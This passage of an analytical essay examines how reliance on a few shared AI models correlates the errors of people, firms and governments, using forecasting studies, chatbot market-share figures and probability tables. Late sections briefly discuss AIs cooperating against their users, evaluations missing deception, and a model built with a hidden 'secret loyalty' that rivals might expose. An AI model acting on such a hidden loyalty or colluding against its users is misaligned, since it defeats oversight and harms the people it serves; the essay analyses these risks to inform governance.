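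AI's errors may also resemble people's. Spiro sorted the questions into five topics, such as technology and geopolitics, and compared how far the models and the Metaculus crowd leaned towards yes in each. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the models' leanings had a correlation of 0.87 with the crowd's, and both overestimated the likelihood of technological events by 25 percentage points. The crowd could hardly have learned these leanings from the models, so Spiro infers that the models learned them from human writing. But a correlation across five topics is weak evidence. On later questions it was −0.28, though the drop could be noise because some topics had only six or eight later questions.

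If the inference is right, the people in an organisation are a weaker check on its AI than the basic model assumes. The last row of the table shows the effect, which is largest when people and AI have equal weight.

### How much weight does the AI get?

Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had passed to human forecasters. He took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the end of January 2023. The crowd tended to move towards what the models would have forecast. But the models were often right, and a crowd that learns from the news also moves towards the truth, so Spiro used a regression to separate the two effects.

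Allowing for the effect of the actual outcome, the crowd moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts, which is an AI weight of 0.02 in the blended model. The 95% confidence interval for the weight ran from −0.03 to 0.07, so the data are compatible with no influence or with a small one, which the study had only a 23% chance of detecting.

That result is only weak evidence about an organisation that depends on AI in late 2026. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, and were about twice as accurate as the models by mean squared error. The site reports a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few members who copied a chatbot would barely move it. The test also covers only the first months after ChatGPT's launch, and Spiro had to use models from 2024 and 2025 as stand-ins for whatever forecasters consulted at the time.

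More recent data on company spending make it unlikely that many firms leave decisions entirely to AI agents, but they do not show that w is low. Stevens and Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, used records from Ramp, an American company that provides corporate payment cards. They found that businesses' use of AI falls sharply outside the working week, and concluded that people still direct and supervise most of it. An analyst who works from Monday to Friday and accepts every AI answer would fit this pattern and have a w of 1.

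People may also be bad at deciding when to trust their AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using it. Usually, the AI recommends a decision and a person accepts or rejects it. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. The alternative was more accurate in every dataset. People often ignored good advice and accepted bad advice, and could not tell the two apart well enough for the usual arrangement to work.

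An organisation can keep an AI's errors from spreading into its people's judgment by recording what they think before they see the AI's answer. Suppose its people are right 70% of the time, its AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Under this arrangement, the organisation would be right 83% of the time. Another organisation could also compare those records with its own.

People may give AI more weight when the models they consult are more similar. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people to predict things such as a person's income or whether an offender would reoffend, then showed them the answers of several AI advisers. When all five advisers agreed, participants largely followed them and were highly accurate. The advice still improved accuracy when one of the five dissented, but not significantly when the advisers split almost evenly.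 Advisers with correlated errors agree more often than independent ones, so they probably also persuade people more often, including when they are wrong.

### How many models serve most users?

Most people who use chatbots use one of three or four. According to the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini account for essentially all web traffic to chatbots in 37 countries, excluding China, and the share of the population that visits them each month rose from 18% to 28% in the year to January 2026. On mobile, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for almost 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026).

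The size of ChatGPT's lead depends on what we count. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) puts ChatGPT at 56.6% of October's web visits to the seven largest chatbots, Gemini at 24.7% and Claude at 11.7%. The analytics firm Graphite also counted app sessions, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that no rival reached 10% in September. Both estimates use data from Similarweb.

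These shares allow a rough estimate of how correlated the AI advice of two random users would be. Two users have a 40% chance of consulting the same chatbot if the shares are measured by web visits, and at least a 66% chance if they are measured by sessions. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured correlations of 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Weighting these correlations by the chance that two users share a chatbot gives an average of 0.72 by visits and at least 0.80 by sessions. The study tested only small and medium-sized models, so the leading chatbots may differ, but 0.8 seems a reasonable input for a population of ordinary users. It is probably too high for a group of actors who each use a different model.

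American businesses' use of AI is almost as concentrated. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Only 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that year, Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that the overlap was 16%, up from 8% a year before.

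Firms that pay both companies do not necessarily get a second opinion. Kharazian suggests that the engineers may prefer one model and the sales team another, in which case nobody compares the two models' answers to the same question. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimates that only 6.4% of AI-buying businesses use open-source models, and describes even that figure as an overestimate.

The customers are also alike. About 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from firms in the data, and most of them are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-service companies. The organisations that rely on AI most may therefore share investors, professional training and commercial pressures as well as models. Governments could be more varied, at least across rival blocs, since China's government is unlikely to take advice from an American model.

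### Shared evaluators, staff and suppliers

Organisations with different AI can still share people and methods. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and researchers continue to move between laboratories, taking their habits and assumptions with them. Laboratories can also share outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, access much like that of its own employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators.

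Only some links of this kind correlate judgments. A shortage of Nvidia chips may delay several laboratories, but it won't change what they believe about the safety of their models. A contractor that writes training examples for several laboratories is more of a concern, because it could teach their models the same mistake. A shared evaluator falls between these cases. If METR's tests miss a certain kind of deception, they will probably miss it at both companies, but when METR discovers a problem at one company, it also learns what to look for at the other.

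Sharing can raise competence as well as correlation. Suppose five laboratories each judge whether a new test for deceptive AI works, and compare three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Majority right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone, right 70% of the time | 84% | 0.2% |
| All adopt the verdict of one evaluator, right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% |
| Each has its own evaluator, right 80% of the time | 94% | 0.03% |

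The first and third arrangements assume independent errors, which makes them look more reliable than they would be. Even so, sharing one excellent evaluator gives a more reliable majority than having none. But it also makes it about 40 times as likely that no laboratory gets the answer right. The best arrangement is several evaluators, even if each is somewhat worse, as long as they don't all use the same methods. OpenAI's choice of four assessors is a step in that direction.

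### When one dissenter is enough

The evaluators' example suggests that correlation matters most when one actor who is right could correct the others. The 80/20 judges described earlier show how much the goal matters. The table compares five of them with five independent judges of the same competence (0.68).

| Outcome | Independent judges | Correlated judges |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is wrong | 19.1% | 23.5% |
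| All five are wrong | 0.3% | 6.6% |
| At least one is wrong | 85.5% | 73.8% |

Correlation makes a wrong majority about a quarter more likely, but a unanimous mistake 20 times as likely. The last row matters when one actor's mistake is enough to cause harm, as with the release of a dangerous virus. In that case, correlation helps, because it concentrates the mistakes in fewer questions.

Additional actors also help more when one dissenter is enough to prevent a mistake than when the majority decides. Going from five of these correlated judges to nine lowers the majority's error rate only from 23.5% to 21.2%, but it cuts the chance that all of them are wrong from 6.6% to 2.7%. The effective number rises only from 2.4 to 2.9, so it doesn't reflect this benefit. The benefit depends on each judge having some chance of avoiding the shared mistake. If the success rate on misleading questions were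 2% instead of 20%, all five would be wrong on 18% of questions, though the majority's error rate would rise only slightly, to about 25%.

A correct dissenter helps only if the others can recognise that the dissenter is right. Among the five correlated judges, a lone dissenter is right 21% of the time, compared with 9% among the independent judges, so dissent deserves more attention when the majority's errors are correlated. Even so, the other four would usually be justified in ignoring a verdict given without evidence. The dissenter therefore needs something that others can check, such as a leaked document or a demonstration of the fault.

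Unanimity among actors who use similar AI is correspondingly weak evidence. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a failure shared by several AI agents can look exactly like genuine agreement.

Sasahara and colleagues show how much disagreement to expect from advisers whose errors are independent. They call a panel visibly divided if at least two advisers are on each side. As the number of advisers n grows, a correct majority and a visible division both become almost certain, at rates that depend on the advisers' competence p. The probability that the majority is wrong shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))ⁿ, and the probability that at most one adviser dissents shrinks roughly like pⁿ. The rates are equal when p² = 4p(1 − p), which gives p = 4/5. Below that competence, a large enough panel is visibly divided more often than its majority is right. This begins at 14 advisers when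 p = 0.7 and at six when p = 0.6.

An observer can test for independence by measuring how often judges split. Five independent judges with a competence of 0.68 would split three to two on 47% of questions, but five of the 80/20 judges would do so on only 26%. If the assessments that five governments publish split much less often than independence predicts, those assessments probably have common causes. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortfall a "dissent deficit", and note that easy questions or unequal competence can also produce one. The test also requires governments to publish their assessments before reading each other's, which few are likely to do on sensitive subjects.

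### Would rival AI projects keep judgments apart?

Some writers doubt that it would matter much for safety whether there were many advanced AI projects or only one. *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that advanced AIs will probably be very similar in structure, and may even share almost all of their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so they could cooperate easily. One commenter writes that if their goals were as alike as their structure, either nearly all AIs would have acceptable goals, or nearly all would have goals that humans don't want and humanity would be doomed.

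On this view, a second or fifth project adds hardly any protection. The blended model supports part of the argument, since actors that give their AI a weight of 0.8 are together worth little more than one judge even if their people disagree completely. Commercial and military competition would also push the weight up, because an actor that ignored a more accurate AI would fall behind one that used it. And if the AIs could cooperate against their users, rivalry between the users would not protect anyone.

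The measurements of AI models support the claim about goals much less than the claim about errors. Two models can miscalculate a city's water use in the same way and still have different goals. People have almost identical genes and often similar schooling, yet their values differ greatly. Companies and governments can also train a model on their own documents and instructions, and Fortier and colleagues' experiment with metaphors suggests that a few repeated examples can be enough to change a particular habit.

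Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) makes a case for several projects that does not depend on the projects making independent errors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought argues that if Western governments merged their AGI projects, fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, and it would be easier to give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. Rival projects have reasons to examine each other's systems and compete on safety, and they would create more centres of power independent of the US government. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that several projects could ease much of the concern about concentrated power.

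Forethought recognises that a single project could have its own checks and balances, but considers them less robust because they would depend on policy and the project could abandon them once it was powerful enough. It also acknowledges that power might become concentrated even with several projects, and that competition can lead them to neglect safety. Its best guess is that a merger would be harmful on balance, though it is very uncertain about the whole question.

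In its argument about malpractice, one dissenter is enough, so correlated errors could weaken the argument considerably. Suppose a company has given its model a secret loyalty, and four outsiders each have a 50% chance of noticing. Each one who notices speaks out 90% of the time if the four are rivals, but only 10% of the time if they are colleagues in a single merged project. These invented figures illustrate how motives and errors interact.

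| Who might notice | Independent blind spots | Identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals | 91% | 50% |
| Four colleagues in one project | 19% | 17% |

Each entry is the chance that somebody exposes the loyalty. Rivalry makes exposure much more likely in both columns, even when the four rivals rely on the same AI to inspect the model. But using similar AI removes almost half of what rivalry could achieve, and a fifth rival with the same blind spots would barely raise the chance of exposure. If two of the four rivals used a different kind of AI with independent blind spots, that chance would rise from 50% to about 74%.

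If one badly built AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, each additional project also adds a chance of building one. Projects that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together, so they would be less dangerous than the same number of independent projects. But the similarity would also make them worse at catching one another's mistakes.
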